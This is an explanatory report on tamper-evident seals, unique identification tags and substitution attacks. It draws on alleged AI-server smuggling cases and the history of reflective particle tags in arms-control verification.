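# Unique Identification Tags and Substitution Attacks on Tamper-Evident Items

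## How swapping the whole item defeats a seal

A tamper-evident seal is a device or material that keeps evidence of an opening, such as the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle or the wire loops that nuclear inspectors close around storage containers. It doesn't keep people out like a lock or alert anyone like a burglar alarm, so an opening goes unnoticed until an inspector looks at the seal. People have used seals for at least 7,000 years, according to *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2002) by Johnston and Garcia, who looked for ways to defeat seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

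A unique identification tag, unlike a seal, distinguishes one object from all the others like it, as a number plate does for a car. Such a tag matters for a sealed box because of substitution attacks, in which someone leaves the seal alone, takes the whole box and puts a duplicate with its own seal in its place. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) calls the substitution of identical components "one of the easiest ways to defeat security seals". Tolk wrote it at Sandia National Laboratories, which had developed tags for counting missiles under arms control treaties.

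### A sealed server and its duplicate

Suppose an agreement obliges a company to keep a server in a particular rack, unopened. In January an inspector sticks a numbered label across the seam of the chassis, so that anyone who lifts the lid will tear it. The inspector records the label's number, 40718, beside the serial number printed on the chassis. The company wants to move the server, so it buys a second one of the same model, prints a chassis plate with the original's serial number, and makes a label that reads 40718. It then puts the duplicate in the original's place and takes the original away with its January label intact.

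In June the inspector returns and finds a server in the right position, so the count is correct. The chassis and label numbers match the January notes. The label lies flat, with no torn edge or trace of solvent, and the inspector correctly concludes that the seal is intact, because nobody has opened the duplicate since the company sealed it. Every check passes because it tests a property that the company deliberately gave the duplicate. A stronger adhesive would not have helped, because the company never had to peel anything off.

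The duplicate here is a decoy that someone presents to an inspector in place of the governed item. The decoy may not have to work, because an empty chassis of the right weight is enough if the inspector never switches the machine on. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice alleges that exporters of AI servers staged non-working replicas in this way, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

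The seal is rarely the expensive part of a swap. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, reported attacks on 244 seal designs, over half of them in use for critical applications. One person with low-tech tools needed a median of 43 seconds per attack, and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. These figures cover resealing with the original seal as well as fitting a counterfeit, and they come from practised assessors. Johnston and Garcia complain that sponsors rarely pay for blind trials with working inspectors, so the times and costs are more reliable than any estimate of how often such an attack would fool someone. In one 2006 trial, however, 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing when they examined packages that a college student had attacked by simple means.

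### Seals, tags and records

In this report, a seal is a device meant to show that someone has opened an item or container. A tag, following Tolk, is an identifying pattern together with whatever attaches it to the item. It may be applied, like a label or a patch of resin, or intrinsic, like the texture of the item's surface.

One of the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses in its inspections of nuclear facilities has both functions, and its life cycle illustrates the other terms. The seal is a wire loop that closes inside a copper cap and base, and has been in service since the 1960s, according to the IAEA. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff add an ID number and random scratches by hand before the seal goes into the field. Recording those marks is enrolment, which means recording an item's identity under trusted conditions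 for later comparison. The resulting record is the reference reading. At a later inspection, the inspector removes the seal and takes it back to headquarters, where staff examine the marks again to get the check reading. The registry is the list of enrolled items with their identifiers, holders and status.

Sandia National Laboratories notes that staff can verify the metal seal's identity only at headquarters, after its removal, so they discover any mismatch after the inspector has left the site. Inspectors can verify a newer IAEA seal, announced in 2022, on site with a handheld device.

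A match shows only that the seal is the enrolled seal. Whether the item behind it is the enrolled item depends on everything in between, which is why the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "sealing system" as the enclosure around the material, the means of applying the seal, and the seal itself. An inspector has to examine all three.

### Why a serial number does not authenticate

A serial number identifies one line in the registry. Without it, an inspector would have to compare each reading with every item on the list. But anyone who can read the number can copy it onto another item. Tolk reports a principle from his colleague Don Bauder that any pattern made to a specified design can be duplicated with the same technology. A serial number is about the easiest pattern to duplicate, because its specification is printed in plain view on the item.

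Authenticating an item means comparing some property that the enrolled item has and that the attacker cannot give to a duplicate with the money and time available. Reflective particle tags, which are patches of clear resin with randomly placed reflective crystals, use separate features for identification and authentication. A strip across the middle carries a binary ID, which the inspector uses to find the right record. A counterfeiter would struggle to reproduce the crystals. *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the inspector compares the IDs first and then the patterns of reflections.

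Johnston and Warner make the same distinction between an inventory tag, for settings with no malicious adversary, and a security tag, which has to withstand counterfeiting and removal. The inspector in the worked case used an inventory tag as a security tag, and a rule could easily build in the same mistake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, check chips' serial numbers by eye, and compare them with inventory records and with the numbers reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control office. These visits would reveal missing chips, unreported chips and bad bookkeeping, and would force a smuggler to leave something plausible behind. They would not expose a careful duplicate, because the smuggler would have copied its numbers from the original and they would match the shipping log and the rack map.

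Moving the number into software does not help much either. The main threat considered in *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021) is an adversary who replaces a device with a malicious one that uses the same software identifiers. The paper instead identifies devices by measurable differences in how nominally identical hardware behaves.

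Three kinds of identity can do more than name an item, and they differ a good deal in what a successful check establishes.

| Identity | What a match proves | What a reading needs |
|---|---|---|
| Applied tag (for example a resin patch with random crystals) | The tag is the enrolled tag. The item is the enrolled item only if nobody could have moved the tag undetected. | Sight of the tag, a reader in nearly the same position as before, and the reference reading |
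| Intrinsic fingerprint (surface texture, hardware behaviour) | The part measured is the enrolled part. There is no separate tag to move, though someone may have changed the parts around it. | An instrument fine enough to pick up the feature, similar conditions each time, and the reference reading |
| Device identity key (a secret cryptographic key unique to one chip) | Something with the use of the enrolled key answered this question. Its location remains open. | A powered chip, a connection to it, a fresh question, and a record against which to check the answer |

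An inspector cannot look at a device key, so the chip has to prove that it holds the secret without disclosing it. *Digitally Mutating NV-FPGAs into Physically Clone-Resistant Units* (2019) describes one way to do this for reprogrammable chips, using a secret cipher unique to each unit in place of a key. At enrolment, a trusted authority stores a private list of paired values for each unit under its serial number. To test the unit later, the authority picks a pair at random and sends one half. The unit computes the other half with its cipher and returns it. If the answer matches, the authority accepts the unit and deletes the pair from the list, so a recording of the exchange cannot be reused. *InterPUF* (2026), a scheme for authenticating the small dies that manufacturers combine in one package, also prevents the reuse of recordings, by mixing fresh random values into every session. Attestation,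 a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it is running, relies on a similar secret.

### Four ways an identity check fails

In the worked case, the attacker defeats the seal by making a second tag that gives the same reading. Copying a printed number takes only a label printer. Keys are harder to copy, but people have done it. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) recounts how the firm NinjaLab cloned a Google Titan security key, a small device for logging in to websites. This took access to the device, 10 hours, $12,000 of equipment and specialised expertise. The same paper describes a defence in which the key and the website each keep a counter of logins. If the website receives a number lower than its own, two devices must be in use. This works because the rightful owner goes on using the original. In a substitution attack, one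 party may hold both the original and the copy, and can keep the original away from the inspector so that the counters never disagree. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat protecting a chip's private key as the main security issue in any scheme where AI chips report their own location, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the report.

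An attacker can take the genuine tag off the original and fix it to the duplicate, which Johnston and Warner call lifting. The check reading then matches because it is a reading of the enrolled tag. Johnston and Garcia conclude that an effective security tag must itself reveal tampering, just as an effective seal must have an identity. Jones recalls in *Improving Tag/Seal Technologies* that the tag and seal programme the US Department of Energy began in the mid-1980s required every device to provide both uniqueness and some form of tamper indication. If the January label had carried a random pattern that the company could not copy, the company would have had to get the label off the original in one piece, which the makers of such labels try to prevent. An identity that resists copying does not rule out substitution, but it makes the seal's resistance to removal useful again.

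A dummy item can also pass inspection by relaying the reading from the genuine one. A company could wire a dummy chassis to the genuine server in a different building, pass the inspector's question along the cable and send back the genuine answer. Asking a new random question each time doesn't prevent this, because the genuine server can answer each one without anyone copying a key or moving a tag. Johnston and Warner include this kind of interception among the common attacks on electronic seals, along with hijacking the display and spoofing the reader from a distance. The IAEA glossary calls for measures which assure the agency that information "actually comes from the particular equipment", which is stricter than requiring only that the information be authentic. Inspectors can partly address the problem by bringing their own reader, as the Department of Energy's programme assumed they would,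 but this protects only the reader's end of the cable.

A slower variant needs no electronics. Two nuclear plants lend each other material between visits, so that an inspector counts the same material at both sites. The IAEA calls this borrowing, and it inspects both plants at once or within a short period to catch it. Unique identifiers would also help, but only if someone compares the readings from both plants.

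The last failure is in the record. If the company had swapped the server before January, the inspector would have enrolled the duplicate, and every later reading would have matched. The same happens if someone later edits the registry entry, or if the person who installs the seal works for the other side. Johnston and Warner list tampering with seal data and planting insiders among the general methods of attack. A registry can also be accurate about every item it lists but omit the ones that matter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips with built-in means of enforcing rules, proposes a chip registry backed by random visits to check that the registered owner still controls the chip. It adds random factory inspections because a chip that was never registered has no entry to check against.

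### The order of the work

An attacker needs only one of these four routes and will presumably take the cheapest, so ruling out substitution starts with assessing the attacker. Tolk first considers motive, which determines how much the adversary would spend on developing a way to duplicate the tag and then on making each copy. For some systems, he estimates that an adversary would spend as much as several million dollars per copy. He then considers access. Items under constant, reliable supervision can use a simple tag, while items left for years in the adversary's hands need a much more secure one. The maker's estimate of how hard a seal is to defeat is a poor guide. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, warns that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate this difficulty, often greatly.

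The designer chooses an identity based on that judgement, then decides how to attach it to the item, since a pattern that no one can copy is little use on a label that comes off whole. Enrolment has to come next, before the item reaches anyone with a reason to swap it. Inspection can only be as good as the reference reading taken at enrolment. Tolk recommends that designers settle most of this while designing the equipment, and he warns against choosing an off-the-shelf tag without considering the verification system around it.

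Maintenance is the last step, and it continues for as long as the item matters because seals wear out and attackers learn. White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals periodically, since a seal left in place for years gives an adversary years to plan. They apply the same reasoning to whole designs; the IAEA's metal seal had been in use for more than 45 years when they wrote. Each replacement is also a new enrolment, which gives an attacker another chance to get a duplicate onto the list. Johnston and Garcia call the whole sequence from procurement to disposal, including data handling and staff training, the "use protocol", and hold that a tag or seal is no better than the protocol around it.

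## Judging the attacker from recorded substitutions

Adversaries differ greatly in the motive, budget and access that Tolk asks about. His upper figure, several million dollars per copy, makes most sense for missiles counted under a treaty, because a government that wanted to hide a missile would not weigh the price of a fake tag against the missile's resale value.

The development cost per copy falls as the attacker makes more copies. Suppose an attacker spends $2 million on learning to copy a tag and $500 on making each copy. One duplicate costs him just over $2 million, but 4,000 cost $1,000 each. Tolk mentions counterfeit holograms on credit cards from Hong Kong. No single fake card would have paid for the equipment, but a counterfeiter can use it to make many cards.

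Access includes information, so Tolk considers both who holds the item and who holds the data needed to duplicate its tag. The buyer of a server usually has both, since the machine, box, labels and packing list arrive together. Tolk also warns that the parties' goals can change during a long treaty, so a designer should not judge the threat by how friendly the other side is when it signs.

Designers have to guess at most of these quantities, but court records and news reports supply a few. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers five American prosecutions. The alleged methods include relabelling goods and using apparently legitimate companies. Because a swap that fooled everyone never reaches a court, such cases indicate only the least that attackers can do.

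### The Supermicro-linked servers

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. The servers in the case contained Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Exporters need a US licence to send those GPU models to China.

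According to the US Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went through Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors value those diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at $510 million or more, about a fifth of that total.

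As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes the defendants' alleged response. Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and planned with Company-1's executives how to manage access during audits. He also helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

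Supermicro carried out one of these audits in August 2025. The servers had already gone to China, so the defendants allegedly stocked a warehouse that Company-1 rented with dummies, physical replicas that did not work. Prosecutors say the scheme used thousands of dummies. The replicas would have passed an audit that only counted the machines, looked at their shape and read their labels. The Justice Department describes no attempt to switch one on or to query the chips inside. Plugging in a few machines picked at random would have exposed the replicas, but a friendly auditor would have defeated that test as well.

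In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, in which export officials check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. Sun and a broker allegedly staged some of the August dummies again. Surveillance cameras recorded them unboxing the machines, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the machines in Supermicro boxes. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

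The two men relabelled the machines as well as the boxes, which suggests they thought the officer might open a box and compare the numbers. They do not seem to have expected anyone to switch a server on. The Justice Department calls the episode an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded, so the case is not evidence that the dummies fooled the government.

Reusing the dummies was risky for the defendants. If the stickers that came off in December were the ones Supermicro's auditors had seen in August, the same chassis appeared under two serial numbers within four months. Close-up photographs from the August visit, showing scratches and other surface marks, could have revealed this, but only if Supermicro had taken them and passed them to the Commerce Department.

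Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which AsiaOne lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives 8 September 2027 as Sun's expected sentencing date. The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or settle the case against Liaw or Chang. Singapore is also investigating. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the Home Affairs Ministry complained in November of limited cooperation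 from Supermicro, which says it has been responsive.

### Genuine processors under a false name

In the Supermicro-linked case, fake servers allegedly carried genuine identities. Federal agents in Texas describe the reverse in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that became public in December 2025. They say smugglers relabelled genuine Nvidia processors as unremarkable goods. The smugglers wanted expensive chips to look cheap, whereas counterfeiters usually do the opposite.

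The evidence comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's affidavit against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company whose parent company is in Beijing. The affidavit has to show only probable cause, and its contents are allegations. Fox describes a network that bought GPUs through straw purchasers, who claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. One Houston company bought at least $60 million worth.

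On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent spent about an hour in a New Jersey warehouse with two men whom the network called engineers. The agent watched them replace the Nvidia labels on GPU baseboards, the large circuit boards that carry several GPUs each, with preprinted ones that said "SANDKYAN", a brand that investigators believe is invented. One of the men said the change was for "export purposes". By the next day the boxes also had new labels, which described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and gave new serial numbers and QR codes. Someone had also covered the anti-tampering tape on the boxes with more tape.

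Nvidia's security tape was a seal, and the smugglers defeated it just by hiding it. An inspector looks for a broken seal only on a box that should have one, and nobody expects Nvidia's tape on a carton of adapters. In the worked case of the server and its duplicate, by contrast, the swap left an intact seal for the inspector to find.

Customs officials had the exporter's declarations to go on. From March to May 2025 the shipping company filed exports of "adapter" goods, stated that they needed no licence, and left the export classification blank. The named exporter's Colorado address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Checking the address or opening a box would have raised suspicion, but would not necessarily have identified the chips. Even after the government detained the goods, agents listed the part and model of 23 baseboards as unknown because the labels had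 been altered. The printed label had been the practical means of identifying those boards, and the smugglers had altered it using a sheet of stickers.

The network checked its own goods much more carefully. When the agents removed the pallets, its members believed that the undercover agent had stolen them, and they agreed to pay him $1 million for their return, but only after an inspection. On 27 May six inspectors, whom Yuan had helped to arrange, opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory that included photographs of both the Nvidia labels and the relabelled boards. They counted 91 Nvidia H200 baseboards, and the network then wired the money. Engineers had also tested earlier shipments on arrival at the logistics company's warehouse. Even so, an inspection against photographs would not have caught a careful duplicate. It was suited to finding missing or damaged goods,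 which were probably what the buyers feared from a thief.

For another batch, a member of the network told one of Yuan's employees to replace the Nvidia labels with fake ones. Yuan told the employee to leave the fake ones off because they might cause problems, so the employee removed the originals and shipped the goods without replacements. A second complaint, sworn by Commerce agent O'Neill (2025) on 2 December, charges Fanyue Gong with conspiracy and smuggling in the same court.

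### Serial numbers at the other end

A copied serial number gives two items the same identity, so someone who sees both can detect the copy. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* describes a similar case from November 2026. Bloomberg had reported that a data centre in Shanghai installed a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the system, traced the numbers to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It said that the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how the equipment got there.

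Plain serial numbers were enough here because the record came from the place where the equipment was in use, and the people there apparently had no reason to falsify it. In Malaysia, a holder could have put the same numbers on a dummy, and an inspector would have found them correct. The method requires records from where the equipment ends up, and an export office cannot count on journalists to obtain them. It also fails if the smuggler relabels the genuine item, as the network in New Jersey did.

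### When the holder wants to catch the swap

Shops face a different attacker. A thief who swaps a payment-card terminal for a doctored one wants the card details that customers will enter afterwards, and he may have only a few minutes at the counter. The shop has a strong incentive to notice the swap, so the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies require merchants to follow, can rely on simple measures. Merchants must keep an up-to-date list of their terminals with the make, model, location and serial number of each, inspect the terminals periodically for tampering and substitution, and train staff to report suspicious behaviour around them.

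A thief can copy a serial number too, but he has to learn it beforehand and prepare a replacement for that particular terminal. Staff who see the device every day may notice a different scratch or cable. The same rules would have done little against Company-1, which allegedly had the servers, the stickers and the warehouse keys, and whose own staff would have kept the list.

### What the attackers could afford

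| Case | Value at stake | What the attacker prepared | What the check covered | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's audit, August 2025 (alleged) | About $2.5 billion of purchases over two years | Thousands of non-working replicas, false leases, a "friendly" auditor | Servers on show in a rented warehouse | An independent auditor switching on machines of the auditor's own choosing |
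| Commerce Department visit, December 2025 (alleged) | The same purchases | Reused replicas, with stickers moved by hair dryer | Not public; the preparations covered boxes, labels and serial numbers | The same test, or comparing surface marks with an earlier visit |
| Relabelled processors, New Jersey, May 2025 (alleged) | $30.3 million of detained goods | Printed labels, false export filings, a company with no real office | The exporter's declaration | Opening a box, then identifying the chips without their labels |
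| Gigabyte system in Shanghai, reported November 2026 | One system with 72 chips | Unknown | Serial numbers in Chinese documents | This check did expose it |

Nobody has published what the dummy servers cost. If each had cost $2,000 and the defendants had needed 5,000, the total would have been $10 million, or 0.4 percent of the purchases they were hiding. Both numbers are guesses, but the cost would have to be many times higher to discourage anyone.

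The goods detained in New Jersey give a better idea of what one item is worth. Fox values them at about $30.3 million in total, so each of the 91 H200 baseboards was worth at most about $333,000, even if the other goods were worthless. A smuggler working for profit earns only the markup on that, so he would not spend millions of dollars copying one machine's tag. Tolk's upper figure therefore seems far too high for this kind of attacker.

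The $1 million payment is a rough guide to what such an attacker would spend. It was about 3.3 percent of the value of the goods, and the same share of a $333,000 baseboard is about $11,000. The network was paying to recover property it had already bought, not to pass an inspection, and it might have paid more. Even so, a designer who assumed a budget of a few hundred dollars per server would be underestimating it. The $11,000 figure is about 2,000 times Johnston and Warner's median of $5 in tools and supplies for defeating a seal.

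In a statement quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition" and said that it gives no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support must make a diverted server worth less to its buyer, but if the prosecutors' figures are right, not by enough to prevent $510 million worth of diversions in three weeks.

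The price of a server does not limit what a government that wants the computing power would spend on a copy. The Justice Department explains the export controls partly by what such chips could add to another country's military potential, and a government seeking that might pay for a copy that no smuggler would find worthwhile. An inspector who cannot tell whether a smuggler or a government is behind a front company has to plan for the government or accept that some swaps will succeed.

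Even a purely commercial smuggler can afford a large development budget. One percent of $2.5 billion is $25 million, which would pay for a lot of engineering to develop a method that worked on every server. A tag that is hard to copy once and easy to copy afterwards, like a hologram, is therefore a poor choice for servers that ship by the thousand. A randomly formed pattern makes every copy expensive, because a counterfeiter who has reproduced one tag has to start again on the next. With the reflective particle tag, that means positioning thousands of reflectors very accurately each time.

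Time would not have been much of an obstacle in these cases. The engineers in New Jersey relabelled whole pallets within about a day. Company-1 had roughly three months between the diversions of spring 2025 and the August audit, and about four more before the Commerce Department's visit. It kept the servers in a warehouse it rented. A tag for such servers has to withstand months of undisturbed work by people with heat, solvents and spare machines to practise on.

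## Choosing an applied tag

Tolk writes that Sandia's engineers wanted the reflective particle tag to resist copying and transfer even after a very determined adversary had kept it for a number of years. That is a harder case than storage in a rented warehouse. The tag also has a long public record, which makes it a good standard for judging other applied tags.

### Crystals, marks and lamps

The crystals in the resin are crushed hematite, an iron oxide whose grains have irregular outlines and flat, shiny facets. In *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014) give the grain size as about 80 micrometres, roughly the width of a human hair. In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues report that Sandia's original recipe was 72 percent hematite by weight. To replace the old supply,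 they obtained ore from the same deposit and had it ground to match the original grain sizes and reflectivity.

Hill, Dressel and colleagues (1994), who worked for BDM, a contractor that tested tags for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, describe the version meant for missiles in *Tagging RDT&E*. An operator prepared and marked a strip less than three inches long on the item, daubed on the mixture, hardened it with a portable ultraviolet lamp and covered it with a clear overcoat. The strip had three alignment marks, each with identification numbers and a set of white squares. Only later versions had the binary ID strip. The operator lined up the reader's cross hairs with a mark, and the software later used the squares to align the new picture with the old one. Alignment matters because the pattern of reflections changes significantly if the reader sits much more than a millimetre from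 its earlier position.

The reader contains a small camera surrounded by lamps. It lights one lamp at a time and takes a picture under each. Under each lamp, only the facets with the right tilt reflect light into the camera, and the rest stay dark. Tolk compares the result to a photograph of a starry sky. BDM's reader took 20 pictures from each position, and the later Sandia reader takes four. Merkle and colleagues used only two lamps in their prototype, for simplicity, but wanted more in the field because each extra angle makes a duplicate harder to produce.

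### Why a photograph fails

Tilting a crystal facet by one degree turns the beam it reflects by two. At 10 centimetres, the working distance of Sandia's hand-held reader, that moves the beam by 3.5 millimetres. The image therefore depends on each crystal's orientation as well as its position. Sandia's standard reader, which docks to a frame around the tag, records only facets within about one degree of the ideal orientation.

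A forger could photograph the tag under the first lamp and print the picture on film. The print may match under that lamp, but under the next lamp the genuine tag lights up a different set of crystals, while the printed dots stay where they were because ink scatters light in all directions. Printing the second set of dots over the first doesn't help, since both sets would then show under both lamps. Merkle and colleagues found that pictures of one tag under different lamps differ as much as pictures of two different tags under the same lamp. In Smartt and colleagues' tests, 8 to 36 percent of the distinctive features matched between readings of the same tag under the same lamp, and less than 1 percent matched when the lamp changed.

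A mould of the surface would also fail, because the facets lie inside the resin and the mould would record only the top of it. A forger might instead engrave a surface whose appearance changes with the angle of the light, as a hologram's does. Tolk's inspection procedure would help here, because the inspector uses a hand-held microscope to confirm that the reflectors have the right size and shape, that they appear to be the right material, and that the light is coming from them. The forger would then have to set thousands of real crystals in resin at measured positions and tilts.

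Even a forgery of that kind might pass a careless reading. Tolk's early readers used an instant camera, and experienced operators could match the "constellations" in two prints very reliably. But they could not always tell whether a constellation had moved slightly, which is the error he would expect in a careful counterfeit. A tag's resistance to copying therefore also depends on how it is read.

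### Bauder's four principles

Bauder, who began this work at Sandia, gave four principles for what can and cannot be copied. Tolk reports them with little evidence, but BDM's tests of other tags allow a partial check.

First, the technology that produces a designed pattern can also duplicate it, which was already a weakness of serial numbers. Microvideography, a system from Pacific Northwest Laboratories, compares magnified pictures of a bar-code label with pictures from an earlier visit. Hill and colleagues examined a limited set of its images and found that labels from one print run looked much alike in the blank areas and along the edges of the bars, but that the texture inside the bars differed from label to label. A forger with the same printer would easily reproduce most of the label but not this texture, which nobody had designed.

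Bauder also held that any surface feature can be duplicated. Tolk acknowledges a limit to the detail that anyone can copy, but says the principle holds at every magnification practical for field use. He cites no experiment. The claim depends on how the microscopes inspectors can carry compare with the tools forgers have, so it should be tested with current equipment before anyone relies on an item's surface texture.

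The next principle is that any two-dimensional pattern can be duplicated, however complicated. If that is right, randomness alone doesn't protect a tag that the inspector reads as a flat image. The company MIKOS offered such a tag, a random mosaic. The inspector laid a transparency of the reference image over it, and an interference pattern appeared if the two matched. The tag was potentially cheap, but a forger who reproduced the mosaic would presumably get the same interference pattern. MIKOS withheld proprietary data that BDM needed for a full assessment, so it remained unclear whether the tag could be counterfeited.

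Finally, Bauder considered a multidimensional pattern produced by random processes the most difficult to copy, but this ranking doesn't mean that such a pattern is impossible to copy. The number of dimensions can also overstate the difficulty. STAR, a fibre-optic seal from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was identified by the random leakage of light between its nine glass fibres. The reader sent light into each fibre in turn, at two wavelengths and two polarisations, and measured what came out of the others, which gave about 300 numbers. Hill and colleagues found that most of the light from a given fibre came out of only two or three others, and that changing the wavelength or polarisation altered the result only slightly. A forger would therefore have had far fewer than 300 independent values to match.

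### Ten prototypes and a stop order

Such a tag was needed because START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, only reduced the number of weapons. An inspector who found a missile would have to work out whether it was one of the permitted ones. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had abolished whole classes of weapon, so finding even one banned missile would prove a violation.

In 1989 the US government was demonstrating the particle tag to the Soviet delegation at the START talks. None of the tags from the US Department of Energy's laboratories, including this one, was ready for production, so the Defense Nuclear Agency hired BDM that September. The contract began at $3.9 million and grew to almost $11 million, of which BDM spent about $1.7 million on the particle tag.

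BDM and Sandia produced ten industrial prototypes of the system. In November 1990 operational staff made tags and read them on mock-ups of missile equipment in sunlight, indoors, in darkness and in the cold. The work required no unusual skill or long training. The equipment caused more problems than the tags. Direct sunlight degraded the pictures, and at about minus 29 degrees Celsius the portable batteries ran down before the reader had warmed up. BDM decided to drop the batteries and have the inspected country supply the power. In laboratory tests with salt fog and fungus, corrosion around tags on aluminium and steel lowered their match scores, while tags on composite materials had no significant problems.

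The team was still modifying two of the sets when, on 18 April 1991, the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition ordered development to stop. The team finished those two, and the Defense Nuclear Agency archived all ten with their software and documents. BDM estimated that six more months of work would make the system ready for procurement. Sandia kept improving the tag itself, and a new resin blend made it brighter, quicker to cure and harder to tamper with.

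In their account of the tag, Hill and colleagues record the order but do not explain it. Military reluctance to have anything attached to a missile is a more plausible reason than the tag's performance, which seems unlikely to explain it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had preferred STAR, which loops around an item, because it seemed less intrusive than a tag that had to be stuck on. Their enthusiasm waned in mid-1990, when meetings made the risks of an early STAR deployment clear. BDM met similar resistance elsewhere. In August 1991 it advised that tagging, even by tracking serial numbers, was unlikely to survive follow-on talks on conventional forces in Europe.

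### The numbers that START used

The negotiators chose a much simpler tag. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number, or a copy of that number, on an intercontinental missile for mobile launchers. The inspected country applies it with its own technology and gives the other side the identifier for each such missile. The other side attaches nothing to the missile, and its inspectors need no special reader.

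By Bauder's reasoning, this is the weakest possible choice, because the country that might cheat already has the technology that made the original number. But the number was only one part of the system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), both START and its successor, New START, signed in 2010, relied on an extensive database, notifications and inspections. The database listed the numbers, types and locations of the weapons, and inspections let each side confirm what the other had declared. New START put identifiers on heavy bombers as well as missiles, and *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, includes a part on the procedures for these identifiers.

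Suppose a country declares 100 mobile missiles, secretly builds another and gives it the number of the 57th. An inspector who sees only one of the two will find a declared number. Inspectors can detect the duplicate only by seeing both missiles or by finding the number at a base where the database says it shouldn't be. If the declared missile had carried a particle tag, an inspector would have discovered the extra missile the first time they tried to read the tag on it.

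A plain number still makes cheating awkward, because a country that puts the same number on two missiles has to keep them apart for as long as the treaty lasts. It also has to hide the extra missile from the satellites both sides use to watch each other. Servers are small and sit indoors, where satellites can't see them, so they need stronger identifiers than missiles do to guard against swaps.

### Other tags in the programme

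BDM assessed several alternatives to the particle tag between 1989 and 1993. One, the nonlinear junction tag from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, was a small circuit of diodes on a ceramic tile. A microwave beam excited the diodes, which sent back a complex mixture of harmonics, and slight differences between the circuits gave each tag its signature. An inspector could have read the tag without touching it, but an attacker could have moved the rigid tile to another item without leaving a sign. When BDM fixed the diodes directly to the surface instead, the harmonics got weaker. The signature also changed too much with temperature for any of BDM's matching methods to compensate, and BDM returned the equipment to Idaho.

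Pacific Northwest Laboratories, working with the manufacturer 3M, put a disc of hematite into tamper tape, the layered plastic label that splits or tears when someone peels it. The tape kept the random pattern and was much easier to install. BDM tested six labels, three of them with noticeably more hematite than the others. After cooling to minus 10 degrees Celsius, the three sparser labels no longer matched their reference readings. Applying a label also stretched it, so matches were better when the inspector took the reference reading after applying it. BDM had earlier declined to develop such a tape for START, partly because it had little confidence that inspectors would detect tampering by an adversary with unlimited resources.

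Besides its lopsided signature, STAR had so much trouble with its connectors and scanner that BDM never took enough readings to establish whether each seal was unique or whether its readings were repeatable. The Idaho laboratory found design problems when it looked for ways to defeat the seal, and the Department of Energy withdrew STAR in June 1991 for more research. Sandia's alternative, Python, used 64 plastic fibres and a blade that cut some of them at random as the seal closed. BDM found a difference between the two seals in 10 categories and judged Python better in 8 of them, but Python was still a design with no working prototype.

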